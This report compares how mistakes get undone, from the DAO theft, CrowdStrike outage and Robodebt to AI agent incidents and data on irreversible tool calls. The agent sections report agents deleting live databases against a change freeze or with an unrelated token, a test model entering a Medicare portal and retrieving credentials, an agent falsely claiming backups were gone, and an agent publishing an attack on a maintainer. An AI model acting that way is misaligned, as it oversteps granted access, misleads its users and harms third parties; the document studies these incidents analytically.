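People watching the ledger noticed the theft within hours, but by then the attacker had moved about 3.6 million ether, nearly a third of the fund. He could not spend it yet because the DAO's code required a child DAO to stay open for 27 days so that others could join before anyone took money out. After that, a proposal to spend the money needed at least two more weeks of debate. The 27-day delay gave everyone else time to act, though it was not designed to stop thieves.

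Bithumb could edit its own database, but nobody had the authority to change the attacker's balance on Ethereum. That balance would change only if enough of the people running the network installed software that changed it.

Ethereum's developers first proposed software that would freeze the money by rejecting any transaction that touched it. They dropped the plan after researchers found that it would let anyone overwhelm the network for free. Computers would have had to run each transaction to find out whether it touched the money, and they would have collected no fee for the ones they rejected. Meanwhile, volunteers used the attacker's method to move most of the remaining ether into child DAOs they controlled, so that other thieves couldn't take it.

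The next proposal was a hard fork, a change to the rules that splits the ledger in two if some users refuse it. The new software contained a one-off instruction to move the ether on 20 July from the DAO and its child funds to a refund program, where members could exchange every 100 tokens for 1 ether. The developers changed only the affected balances. Returning the whole ledger to its state on 17 June would have erased a month of payments between people who had nothing to do with the DAO.

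In a vote weighted by how much ether each voter held, more than 85% supported the change, although the holders of most of the ether did not vote. Most of the network then installed the new software. On the new ledger, DAO members could get back the ether they had invested.

A minority refused because they had chosen Ethereum on the understanding that nobody could alter its entries. They feared that changing the ledger once, even for a good cause, would make it easier to change again for a worse one, perhaps under pressure from a government. Some also argued that the program was the contract, so the attacker was entitled to the money it paid him, much as B2C2 was entitled to keep the proceeds of trades at a price no sensible buyer would have agreed to.

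Supporters replied that the investors had never consented to the theft and that the DAO held about one-seventh of all ether, which was too much to leave with a thief. This is a good argument for acting in that case, but it gives no rule for later cases. In November 2017, a user accidentally destroyed code that hundreds of other people's digital wallets depended on, locking up more than 500,000 ether. The same kind of fix was technically possible, but a proposal to release the money did not win enough support.

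The minority kept the original ledger running under the name Ethereum Classic. Everyone who had owned ether before the split now owned the same number of coins on both ledgers, and within days people were trading the old coins too. The attacker still had his 3.6 million coins on Ethereum Classic. At first, a payment signed for one ledger was also valid on the other, so a customer withdrawing ether from an exchange could copy the payment onto the original ledger and collect the exchange's Ethereum Classic coins as well.

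Authority was the most clearly missing of Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration, and the users could create it only for those who agreed to use the new ledger.

### CrowdStrike

CrowdStrike sells security software that automatically downloads new instructions as the company learns of new threats. At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, it sent out a faulty set, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The instructions made the software try to read memory it had no permission to use, which crashed Windows. CrowdStrike withdrew them at 05:27, as SiliconANGLE (2024) reports.

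CrowdStrike took 78 minutes to go back to the previous version. It could do this because it controlled the servers that sent out the updates, and the change protected every computer that connected after 05:27. Even so, about 8.5 million computers are believed to have been affected, according to TechRadar's *CrowdStrike reveals what went wrong*. They included machines at airlines, hospitals and banks.

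CrowdStrike's correction did not repair the Windows computers that had already crashed. Each had a copy of the faulty file and loaded it again whenever it restarted. Some stayed on long enough to download the correction, but others crashed first. CrowdStrike's *Statement on Falcon Content Update for Windows Hosts* gave the owners of those computers manual steps to follow.

CrowdStrike could publish instructions, but in most cases someone on site had to start the computer in a special recovery mode, find the file and delete it. If the disk was encrypted, they also needed a 48-digit recovery key for that machine, and some organisations had stored their keys on servers that had crashed as well. If half of the 8.5 million computers each needed a fifteen-minute visit, the repairs would take more than a million hours of work.

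Withdrawing a cause is enough when the effect lasts only as long as the cause does. Correcting the opening hours on a shop's website helps the next visitor, but not the customer who has already driven there and found the door locked. CrowdStrike's faulty update left a file on each computer that kept causing crashes after the company had stopped distributing the update, so someone had to reach every computer separately to undo the effects.

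Withdrawing a faulty update and repairing the damage may also be the work of different people. CrowdStrike withdrew the update itself, while thousands of organisations had to repair their own machines. A company that measures its response by how quickly it can switch back to an earlier version measures only the part it controls. In Waghmare and Sufi's classes, the update would count as restorable for CrowdStrike, but the crashed computers were hard to recover.

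Recovery took days. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of its Windows sensors, the copies of its software on customers' computers, were online by 24 July compared with the week before the update. By 29 July the figure was about 99%, within the normal weekly variation of about 1%. These percentages include sensors on computers that never crashed, so they are a poor guide to how long the affected owners waited. They also count a machine as online even if its owner lost work in the crash.

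Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and said it had to reset 40,000 servers by hand. Its planes could fly again once the systems were back, but a passenger who had missed a wedding could get only a refund. Delta sued CrowdStrike that October. CrowdStrike replied that other airlines had recovered much faster and blamed Delta's technology. If CrowdStrike is right, how long the recovery took depended partly on choices Delta had made years earlier.

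### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover welfare payments it believed people should not have received. Its calculation, which the government largely automated in 2016, spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly over the 26 fortnights of the year. But entitlement to benefits depended on what the person had actually earned in each fortnight.

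Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half. Her yearly income is A$26,000, an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The system uses that average as her income for the fortnights when she claimed benefits and earned nothing, then sends her a debt notice. To challenge it, she may have to find payslips from several years ago. Many people could not find their payslips, or paid because they assumed the government was right.

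The government had full control of this ledger and could have cancelled every debt at any time. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported in July 2023 that government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that the law did not allow debts to be calculated this way. By January 2017, newspapers were reporting many complaints. That year, members of a tribunal that reviewed benefit decisions began ruling against individual debts because averaging did not prove them. An appeal would have brought the question before a court, but the government did not appeal and kept sending notices to other people.

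In November 2019, the Australian government stopped relying on income averaging alone to calculate welfare debts, shortly before it conceded a test case in the Federal Court. The case concerned Deanna Amato, whose tax refund the government had taken to pay a supposed debt. In May 2020, the government announced that it would refund the money it had collected on debts based on averaging.

According to the Federal Court in 2021, the government had wrongly claimed about A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The government could repay the A$751 million and cancel the rest because it had records of whom it had charged and what they had paid. It also paid A$112 million, including legal costs, in a settlement the court approved in June 2021. Each person's share depended on how much they had paid and how long the government had kept it, so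 this payment worked much like interest.

Interest compensates people for losing the use of their money, but the debts had also done other harm. The Royal Commission heard from people who had gone without food or medicine, borrowed to pay, or become afraid to open their post. Some had stopped claiming benefits they were entitled to because they did not want another debt. Two mothers gave evidence about sons who had taken their own lives after receiving debt demands. The Commission said it was confident that there had been other such deaths. Its report called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

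The government could refund the A$3,000 that someone had paid in 2017, but the refund could not undo the three years she had spent believing she was in debt, or being treated as dishonest by debt collectors.

Holmes did not recommend a general compensation scheme. People had suffered in such different ways that she saw no workable rules for deciding who should get what, and she thought the money would do more good if the government used it to raise benefits. However, higher benefits would give nothing to victims who have since found work, and many of the current claimants they would help were never affected.

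The class action members later challenged the 2021 settlement, using evidence from the Royal Commission about what officials had known. In September 2025, almost six years after the scheme stopped using averages alone, the government agreed to pay them a further A$475 million, plus legal and administrative costs, subject to the Federal Court's approval. This was compensation for harm that the refunds had not covered.

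Robodebt shows that mistakes in a closed ledger can be hard to undo. Noticing an error early does little good if the people with the authority to reverse it refuse to accept that it is one. Bithumb and the Australian government both controlled their records, but Bithumb corrected most of its entries within hours, while the false debts remained for years and people arranged their lives around them.

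### What these cases cannot show

Four cases cannot show how often mistakes can be undone. These four are well documented because they were large and left something for courts, regulators or journalists to examine. Errors that are reversed quickly and completely rarely get that attention. Few people would have heard of Bithumb's earlier mistaken payouts without the larger one. Kim reports that Bithumb's chief executive told parliament that the company had made two before February 2026, both very small, and had recovered both.

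A better count would need agreement on what to include. Between 2020 and April 2026, the five largest Korean exchanges reported 57 hacking and system incidents, but Lee notes that they used different definitions. Gopax counted errors that stopped users from seeing their balances. Bithumb counted a system failure only if all its users had trouble with core services for at least ten minutes.

The effects of distance and delay are also impossible to separate in these cases. Bithumb's error spread the least beyond the company's own books, but the company also noticed it within 20 minutes. Robodebt affected people's lives the most, and it continued for years after the first warnings. A faulty benefits system might have done little lasting harm if it had been stopped in its first week. No one can know what Ethereum's users would have done without the 27-day delay, although they would have had much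 less time to reach agreement.

Bithumb's 99.7% recovery figure is a share of coins, most of which had never existed, while CrowdStrike's 99% is a share of connected sensors. The similar percentages therefore don't mean that the two companies undid their errors equally well. Both figures come from the companies themselves.

None of the four systems was an AI agent. A person at Bithumb entered the wrong unit, and the other three systems followed instructions that people had written. An agent could also pay the wrong amount, but it might then try to fix the mistake and take further steps that nobody had planned.

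## Incident reports from AI agents

Since 2025, people have published accounts of AI agents that deleted databases, opened files without permission or posted attacks on named individuals. Courts and inquiries have examined few of these accounts, so the evidence is thinner than for the exchanges or Robodebt. How much anyone could undo depended largely on whether the agent had deleted data, disclosed it or published a statement.

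### Deleted data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for founders of software companies, was building an app with an agent from Replit, a service for writing and running software in a web browser. He posted his progress on X. On about the ninth day, the agent deleted the app's live database, which held records on roughly 1,200 executives and as many companies, even though Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes.

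When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent replied that it had destroyed every earlier version and that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and said the company had backups that customers could use to restore a whole project. Replit also began automatically separating test databases from live ones.

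A language model can produce a confident answer about backups without checking whether any exist. If Lemkin had believed this answer, he might have spent weeks rebuilding records that Replit still had. An owner who wrongly thinks data is gone can also destroy it, for instance by closing the account that holds the backups.

The next case involved a similar misunderstanding, and this time the customer's dashboard was misleading too. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage bookings, payments and customer records. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the company's live database. The founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion the next day in a long post on X, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*.

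The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine job in a test environment, it found that some login details did not match. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, the equivalent of a disk, at PocketOS's hosting company, Railway. It used an access token (a password for programs) from an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and did not know that it could also delete data. Railway's system carried out the request without requiring confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and erased the live database and the backups that PocketOS could see, which were on the same volume.

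On Saturday morning, drivers arrived to collect cars from firms that had no record of their bookings, because PocketOS had gone back to a three-month-old copy of its database. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the database, although the payment company was still billing them.

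Many reports of the case rely on that first post, which Crane wrote before Railway recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reproduces Crane's later message, in which he wrote that Railway's chief executive had told him of the recovery. Leib (2026) quotes both men in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, and they agree that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes after the chief executive stepped in. In Railway's own account, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab writes that the customer is "back up with all their data".

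The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* mentions the recovery but still reports a three-month gap, apparently carried over from Crane's first post. Later statements from Crane, the founder, and Railway, the host, both indicate that data was recovered, and Crane had no obvious reason to flatter a company he had just publicly accused. But the claim that all the data came back is Railway's, and neither side has published a comparison of the records before and after.

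Railway could restore the database because it kept a second set of backups at another site, in case of a fire or a hardware failure. Abdelwahab explains that deleting the volume had made the backups look unavailable on the customer's screen. Crane therefore had good reason to think his newest copy was three months old.

The 30 minutes also covers only the last part of the wait. From Friday afternoon until Sunday, the rental firms lacked their recent records and entered bookings by hand into the old copy. Restoring Friday's database could have erased those bookings unless someone merged the two versions. Neither company has explained how they handled this.

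Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but the route the agent used did not. Railway has since added the same delay there.

A smaller deletion could have been harder to reverse. A Railway customer with no dashboard backups lost a business's bookings, customer details and financial records to a single command run inside the database, and asked for the same recovery. According to the accepted answer in the company's forum thread *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, Railway could not help because its safeguards covered the loss of a volume, and this volume was intact and the command had run correctly. The customer had saved the raw database files and was trying to reconstruct the records from the write-ahead log, the kind of log that Gray described in 1980. The customer did not mention an agent, but an agent with access to a database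 could run the same command.

A third deletion, in October 2026, may not have involved an agent. The Swedish channel TV4 postponed a season of the reality show *The Challenge* from 22 November to 2027 because the finished edit had disappeared. Unnamed sources told the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted it, according to TechRadar's *Rogue AI agent reportedly deletes full season of Swedish TV show*. TV4 confirmed the loss but blamed a technical fault.

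TV4's programme director, Mia Lindqvist, later called the claim untrue, according to Observator News' *Un sezon întreg al unui reality-show, pierdut înainte de premieră* (2026). The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge* reports that by the afternoon TV4 was blaming "the human factor" at Mastiff, the production company. There is good evidence that the edit was lost, but not that an agent was involved, so the case does not belong in a count of agent incidents.

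Tom's Hardware reports in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* that Mastiff's backup failed but the raw footage survived. The editors can remake the season from that footage, though Aftonbladet's source said that several hundred days of work had been lost and that several hundred people would be needed. The editors will have to repeat thousands of small choices about what to cut, and some will come out differently. Crane's customers did a similar reconstruction when they pieced together their bookings from emails.

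### Disclosed information

In June 2026, OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on research questions. One task was to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. The model was supposed to use published statistics. When it had trouble finding the figure, it gained non-public access to a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system.

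OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). According to the extracts in IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the agent ran commands on the Medicare portal, retrieved internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics, and wrote some files of its own. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened anyone's medical records. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

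Nobody at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, learned of this for twelve weeks. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out the dates, from emails and text messages that the government released in November:

- 19 June, Australian time: the agent enters the portal;
- 12 August: OpenAI has documented the incident internally by this date, after a review of past test runs;
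- 10 September: OpenAI emails a public address for reporting security problems;
- 11 September: Services Australia's staff find the email in a daily check;
- 15 September: they confirm the weakness and take the portal offline.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October that the company's response "was not good enough", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). He also agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

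The credentials are the easiest to deal with of the things the agent retrieved. A credential is a password or key that lets a person or program into a system, and once the agency replaces it, every copy of the old one stops working. But replacing a credential in September would not undo anything someone had done with it in July. No such use has come to light in this case.

The agency has to know that a credential has leaked before it can replace it. OpenAI's email of 10 September reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, and a briefing for the responsible minister eight days later repeated this. OpenAI's public statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. iTnews' *OpenAI agent accessed "credentials" via Medicare data portal* suggested that this might explain the government's alarm. An agency that relied on the first notice would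 have had no particular reason to change its credentials. Whether Services Australia has changed them is not clear from the correspondence or from OpenAI's statement.

Nobody can replace the contents of a file in the same way. The agency can make some of what leaked less useful, and the government plans to move the portal's data to a newer site. Details of how the old system works should matter less after that. If the agent had opened medical records, new passwords would have protected the records from the next intruder, but patients would still have lost the privacy of their diagnoses.

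OpenAI could also delete its copies, which would help because it is known to have them and is cooperating. The government would have to take OpenAI's word that it had deleted them or inspect its systems. If OpenAI had already used the session to train a model, deleting the files would not remove whatever the model had learned from them.

Notification lets the recipient take steps that can prevent further harm. An agency can close the weakness, replace credentials, remove files the agent left behind and search its records for other intruders. A person whose bank details have leaked can block a card or look out for fraud. But the information remains known to whoever has seen it, and each week of delay leaves more time for someone to misuse it. OpenAI seems to have become quicker to notify those affected. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports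 that the company told the New South Wales government about a later incident within 48 hours.

Other agents being tested reached outside systems that year, and by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unintended actions by its agents.

### Published statements

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh rejected a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts, and the project had reserved that simple task for people learning to contribute. The agent looked up his past work and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice and of protecting his own position.

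The same account soon posted an apology. Someone later came forward as the agent's operator and said they had not ordered the attack or read it before it was posted. This claim is hard to check because the person stayed anonymous.

The apology was at best compensation for the attack, which people went on to quote on forums and news sites. Shambaugh also kept its words in circulation by quoting long passages in order to answer it. He wrote on his blog that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen took the agent's side. He also worried that a future employer's AI system might search for his name, find the accusation and treat it as true.

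The dispute then led to another false publication, an article about it on the technology news site Ars Technica with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to Shambaugh. The site withdrew the article and published a retraction. Trofimov and Novikov's phantom compensation fits this sequence well. The article was an outsider's reaction to the agent's post, and neither the agent nor its operator could have withdrawn it. Ars Technica could, but some readers would have seen the article and not the retraction.

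Shambaugh might not have wanted everything removed. He says he asked the site that hosted the agent's code to keep the agent's account online as a public record of what had happened. Someone who has to answer an accusation may need to show others what it was and where it came from.

### Where the other copies were

The table includes the television edit for comparison, although TV4 denies that an agent was involved.

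| Action | Who held an independent copy | What was recovered | What was not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit agent deletes a live database, July 2025 | Replit, in its rollback system | The database, according to Lemkin | The time he lost |
| Agent deletes PocketOS's database and visible backups, April 2026 | Railway, at another site | All the data, according to Railway | A weekend's normal business for the rental firms |
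| Someone or something deletes a finished television season, by October 2026 | Nobody for the edit; Mastiff for the raw footage | The means to edit the season again | The edit and the premiere date |
| OpenAI agent retrieves non-public Medicare files, June 2026 | OpenAI | Control of the portal, which the agency took offline | The secrecy of the files |
| Agent publishes an attack on a maintainer, February 2026 | Readers, news sites and Shambaugh himself | An apology | Control over copies and readers' opinions |

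These cases suggest that people can reverse a deletion if a separate copy survives, but can't reverse a disclosure. Part of this follows directly from Waghmare and Sufi's conditions for exact restoration. Five cases add little support to either point, but they are more useful for showing where this simple rule fails.

For deletions, a surviving copy is not always enough:

- Somebody has to know about it. Lemkin's agent denied that one existed, and Crane's dashboard hid it.
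- It has to be recent. PocketOS's older copy left out three months of bookings.
- It has to be out of reach of whatever deleted the original. The backups on PocketOS's own volume were not.
- Its holder has to be able and willing to use it. Crane depended on Railway for this, and the customer on the forum found that Railway's backups did not cover a command run inside a working database.

Even a complete copy restores only the data. Restoring a booking on Sunday did not provide a car to a driver who had gone home without one on Saturday.

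For disclosures, the rule is correct about secrecy but overstates the harm. Replacing a leaked password can prevent almost all the damage if nobody has used it yet. The Medicare statistics were aggregates that the government considered non-sensitive, so their exposure may never hurt anyone. Some disclosures can be fully reversed, as when a file goes to the wrong colleague and she deletes it without opening it. The number of people or organizations that have the information also matters. Australia's parliament could question OpenAI, a single company, in public, but nobody could list everyone who had read the attack on Shambaugh.

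An independent copy therefore helps after a deletion but does harm after a disclosure. Keeping backups in more places protects an organisation against deletion, but it also gives agents and intruders more places to find the data. Railway's offsite copy saved PocketOS, but it was also a second set of rental customers' personal details that needed protection.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

Most of these accounts come from people with something at stake. Crane had already contacted lawyers when he wrote his first post, and Railway's account of the recovery also advertises its tools for agents. Crane's statements are also hard to reconcile. In the first, he said he had alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, and he quoted a reply. In the later one, he said the chief executive acted "the moment he found out", which would have been two days after the deletion.

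The Medicare case rests largely on OpenAI's review of its own agent, and Services Australia began with OpenAI's description when it searched its logs. *Doubts grow over claims OpenAI agent hacked Australian Medicare portal* (Martin, 2026) reported on 25 September that neither OpenAI nor the government had released the agent's activity logs. Archived code from the site suggested that the portal might have directed visitors to an entry point that needed no password. If so, the agent may have done less to get in than the government implied, but that would not make the files it retrieved any more secret.

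The agents' explanations are even weaker evidence. Crane published his agent's reply as a confession, and Lemkin's agent wrote that it had panicked. Each model wrote its explanation afterwards, in answer to a question. The explanation may correctly describe which command the agent ran, since that was in the session's record, but it is poor evidence of why the agent ran it. Lemkin's agent was also wrong about whether its action could be reversed.

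Public databases of AI incidents can preserve an early version of events. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) has a machine-written summary that records "significant data loss" but omits the recovery, which the AI Incident Database entry mentions. A researcher who counted permanent losses from the OECD summary alone would wrongly include PocketOS.

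As with Bithumb and Robodebt, the dramatic cases are the ones that become known. Crane's post had more than 6.8 million views within days, according to Leib. The published cases probably overstate how often deletions are serious and may overstate how often recovery takes days.

The bias is probably reversed for disclosures. People notice a deletion because something stops working, and Crane had contacted Railway within ten minutes. When an agent copies a file, the original stays in place and the system keeps working. Services Australia noticed nothing for twelve weeks. OpenAI found the Medicare incident only because another breach had prompted it to review records of what Information Age describes as billions of test and training runs.

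## How often deployed agents take irreversible actions

Incident reports can't show how often agents take irreversible actions, because they leave out the actions that caused no trouble. Estimating the rate requires a sample of everything agents do. The companies that run the models are well placed to collect one, since every request passes through their systems.

### A sample of a million calls

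Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined 998,481 tool calls drawn at random from the company's public API, through which other companies' software uses its Claude models. Privacy rules kept the researchers from reading the calls, so they had Claude classify each one from its context, including the instructions and the preceding conversation.

About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. In 80%, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

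The figures for human involvement are probably too high. When Anthropic checked some of Claude's classifications by hand, the ones that ruled out human involvement were nearly always right, but Claude sometimes counted a person as involved when none was. This might happen, for example, when the agent was only screening a customer's message for abuse.

The headline figures don't show how many irreversible calls had no human involved. If people were as likely to be involved in those calls as in any others, about 0.2% of the sample, or some 2,000 calls, would have been both irreversible and unattended. The real number could be lower if companies watch outgoing emails more closely than file searches. It could also be higher, because some agents routinely send messages by themselves. Claude rated one group of calls, from agents that automatically sent meeting reminders, an average of 7.6 out of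 10 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk.

Small classification errors can greatly distort the estimate when the category is this rare. If Claude wrongly flagged 0.4% of the reversible calls, half of the 8,000 flagged calls would be false alarms. If it raised no false alarms but missed half of the irreversible calls, the true rate would be 1.6%.

Claude also assessed each call without seeing the surrounding events, so it could not tell whether a financial trade was real or part of a test, or whether someone reviewed an email after the agent had finished with it. The deletion of PocketOS's database would probably have looked irreversible in such a sample, although Railway reversed it. The calls that copied files from the Medicare portal might have looked like harmless reading.

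The sample has other limits:

- It covers only one provider, and agents that use other companies' models may behave differently.
- Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, where people often keep earlier versions of their files. Agents that handle sales or payments would probably take irreversible actions more often.
- It covers late 2025 to early 2026, and the use of agents has changed quickly since then.
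- It counts calls, not tasks, so long tasks weigh more. Suppose a coding agent makes 196 reversible calls, and a customer-service agent makes four, the last of which sends an email. Only 0.5% of the calls are irreversible, but half of the tasks include one.

Anthropic planned to extend the analysis, but no newer rate of irreversible actions seems to have appeared. Anthropic's later study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026 was instead about whether people without formal coding experience can direct a coding agent through complex work.

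### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action, but the user can switch to automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval about 20% of the time, while those who had reached 750 sessions used it over 40% of the time.

More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from checking every step in advance to watching the work and stepping in when it goes wrong.

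Other explanations are possible. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

Even if the interpretation is right, watching an agent and interrupting it works much better for reversible actions than for irreversible ones. A programmer who sees a bad edit can stop the agent and restore the file, but by the time she sees a bad email, it has already been sent. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, which left very little time for anyone to notice and react.

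On the API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds. The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

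An agent can also stop on its own before it acts. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 11% were to get approval or confirmation for an action. Stopping helps only if the agent identifies which actions need approval, and Anthropic warns that Claude may not be stopping at the right moments.

Anthropic argues against requiring a person to approve every action, because this would slow the work without necessarily making it safer. That argument is weaker against a rule that covers only irreversible actions. If 0.8% of calls are irreversible, such a rule would interrupt a task of 100 calls less than once on average, provided that the system could identify those calls.

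### From one call to a long task

A rate of 0.8% sounds small, but agents make many calls. If each call had the same chance of being irreversible, regardless of the others, the probability of at least one irreversible action in *n* calls would be

1 − (1 − 0.008)^*n*

| Calls in the task | Probability of at least one irreversible action |
|---|---|
| 10 | 8% |
| 50 | 33% |
| 100 | 55% |
| 500 | 98% |

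This is the chance of any irreversible action, whether or not it was a mistake. Somebody presumably wanted most of the emails sent. If one irreversible action in a hundred were a mistake, the chance of such a mistake in 100 calls would be about 0.8%.

However, calls are not independent. An agent that has just emailed one customer is likely to email the next, while an agent that is fixing a program may never contact anyone. At the measured rate, 1,000 tasks of 100 calls each would include 800 irreversible calls. If 20 agents sending email make 40 of those calls each, only 2% of the tasks include an irreversible action. If 800 agents make one each, such as publishing a finished result, 80% of the tasks do. Both cases fit a rate of 0.8% per call, so the 55% figure could be far too high or too low.

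Anthropic can't use its API data to determine how often a task includes an irreversible action because it has no reliable way to tell which calls belong to the same task. A sample of whole tasks would be more useful than a sample of individual calls to someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised for an afternoon.

### Tools available and calls made

A count of the tools that agents can use gives a very different impression. Waghmare and Sufi compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers (programs that offer tools to agents) and assigned each tool to one of their five classes.

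| Class | Number of tools | Share of the registry |
|---|---|---|
| No effect | 333 | 62.1% |
| Restorable | 31 | 5.8% |
| Compensable | 18 | 3.4% |
| Hard to recover | 39 | 7.3% |
| Irreversible | 115 | 21.5% |

Of the 203 tools that change anything, 115 are in the irreversible class, or 57%.

This is consistent with the 0.8%, because the registry counts each tool once, however often agents use it. For example, an email service might offer four tools, for searching messages, reading them, saving a draft and sending a reply. Only saving and sending change anything, and only sending is irreversible, so 50% of the tools that change something are irreversible. An agent that makes a total of 115 search and read calls, saves nine drafts and sends one reply makes 125 calls, of which one, or 0.8%, is irreversible.

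The two studies also rate different things. Claude rated each particular call, while the registry starts from the broadest effect a tool could have. A tool that runs any database command therefore starts as irreversible in the registry, even if an agent mostly uses it to look things up. Further rules can lower the class for particular requests.

Tools that change things can be used more than their number suggests. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) classified 177,436 published tools by whether they read data, analyse it or act on something outside the agent. Tools that act made up 36% of the total but 65% of downloads. Their share of monthly downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026.

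Downloads are only a rough guide to use, because Stein could count installations but not how often the tools were called. Many of these tools edit files, which people can often restore. Still, the trend suggests that a rate of irreversible actions measured in early 2026 may not last, since agents can take such actions only with tools that act.

### Disagreement over the labels

Both the 57% and the 0.8% depend on someone correctly judging what people could undo. When Sufi reviewed the registry, he agreed with only about half of the draft labels, choosing a more cautious class for 67 tools and a less cautious one for six. He left two payment tools unrated because there was too little evidence of what they did.

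The match rate would be higher for a typical selection of tools. The review included every tool in the restorable and compensable classes, where the reviewer disagreed most, but only about a tenth of the tools with no effect. If his ratings followed the same pattern across the whole registry, about 74% would match, and the irreversible share among tools that change anything would rise from 57% to about 65%.

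Many of the disagreements arose over circumstances that aren't clear from a tool's name, such as who would have to carry out the recovery and whether an outsider might notice the change. Some came from oversights. For example, an AI system suggested "no effect" for a tool that searches a web page, and Sufi approved the rating, but both had missed an option that makes the tool save its results to a file.

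Anthropic's yes-or-no question avoids some of these difficulties, because Sufi mostly agreed with the registry about which tools were irreversible. But he reclassified 20 of the 33 "hard to recover" tools he reviewed as irreversible. A rate like 0.8% could therefore change noticeably depending on how actions that someone might be able to reverse with enough help are classified.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) studied 207 incidents and exploits involving agents and computer files, and concluded that neither users nor agents could reliably recognise what a tool call would do to those files. In 42% of the reports, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. A user who approves a command because it seems to affect only one folder may not realise that it also affects others.

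### What tools declare about themselves

An agent would need to guess less if each tool came with a reliable description of its effects. MCP has optional hints that let developers mark a tool as read-only, destructive, safe to repeat or "open world", meaning it interacts with outside systems. Nothing enforces these hints, and developers can get them wrong.

To check how developers use these hints, Trofimov and Novikov copied the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and queried every server with a remote address for its list of tools. Just over half responded, listing 98,291 tools in total. Of these tools, 74.0% had at least one hint and 61.7% had all four.

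These figures overstate how often developers in general fill in the hints, because one publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint on each one, mostly from a template. Among the other publishers' tools, 52.8% had at least one hint and 30.3% had all four.

The destructive hint is the only one about risk, and it is meaningful only for tools that can make changes. Trofimov and Novikov found a meaningful value on 12.9% of the tools, and 3.1% were marked destructive. The share that can do something irreversible could be higher, because a developer could honestly mark a tool that sends email as non-destructive. Sending an email can't be undone, but it deletes nothing.

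Waghmare and Sufi compared the hints for 481 tools with their own labels and found that the two implied different classes for 118 tools. Ten tools they had labelled irreversible had a read-only hint. Either the hints or the label could be wrong in a given case, but no combination of hints meant "compensable", so the hints could never match that label.

Even accurate hints would leave out most of what a system needs to know before it relies on being able to undo an action. The table follows Trofimov and Novikov, with examples added.

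| What the system needs to know | When it matters | Closest hint |
|---|---|---|
| How the service recognises a repeated request | An agent may have paid an invoice already | "Safe to repeat", which supplies no identifier |
| Where to check whether a call took effect | The connection drops during a payment | None |
| What would compensate for the action, and what counts as success | A traveller cancels a flight and pays a fee | None |
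| Whether the agent can prepare the action without releasing it | An offer letter is waiting for approval | None |
| Whether the order of two changes matters | Two agents update the same price list | None |
| Who can see the effect, and when | A supplier may act on an offer | "Open world", which identifies nobody |

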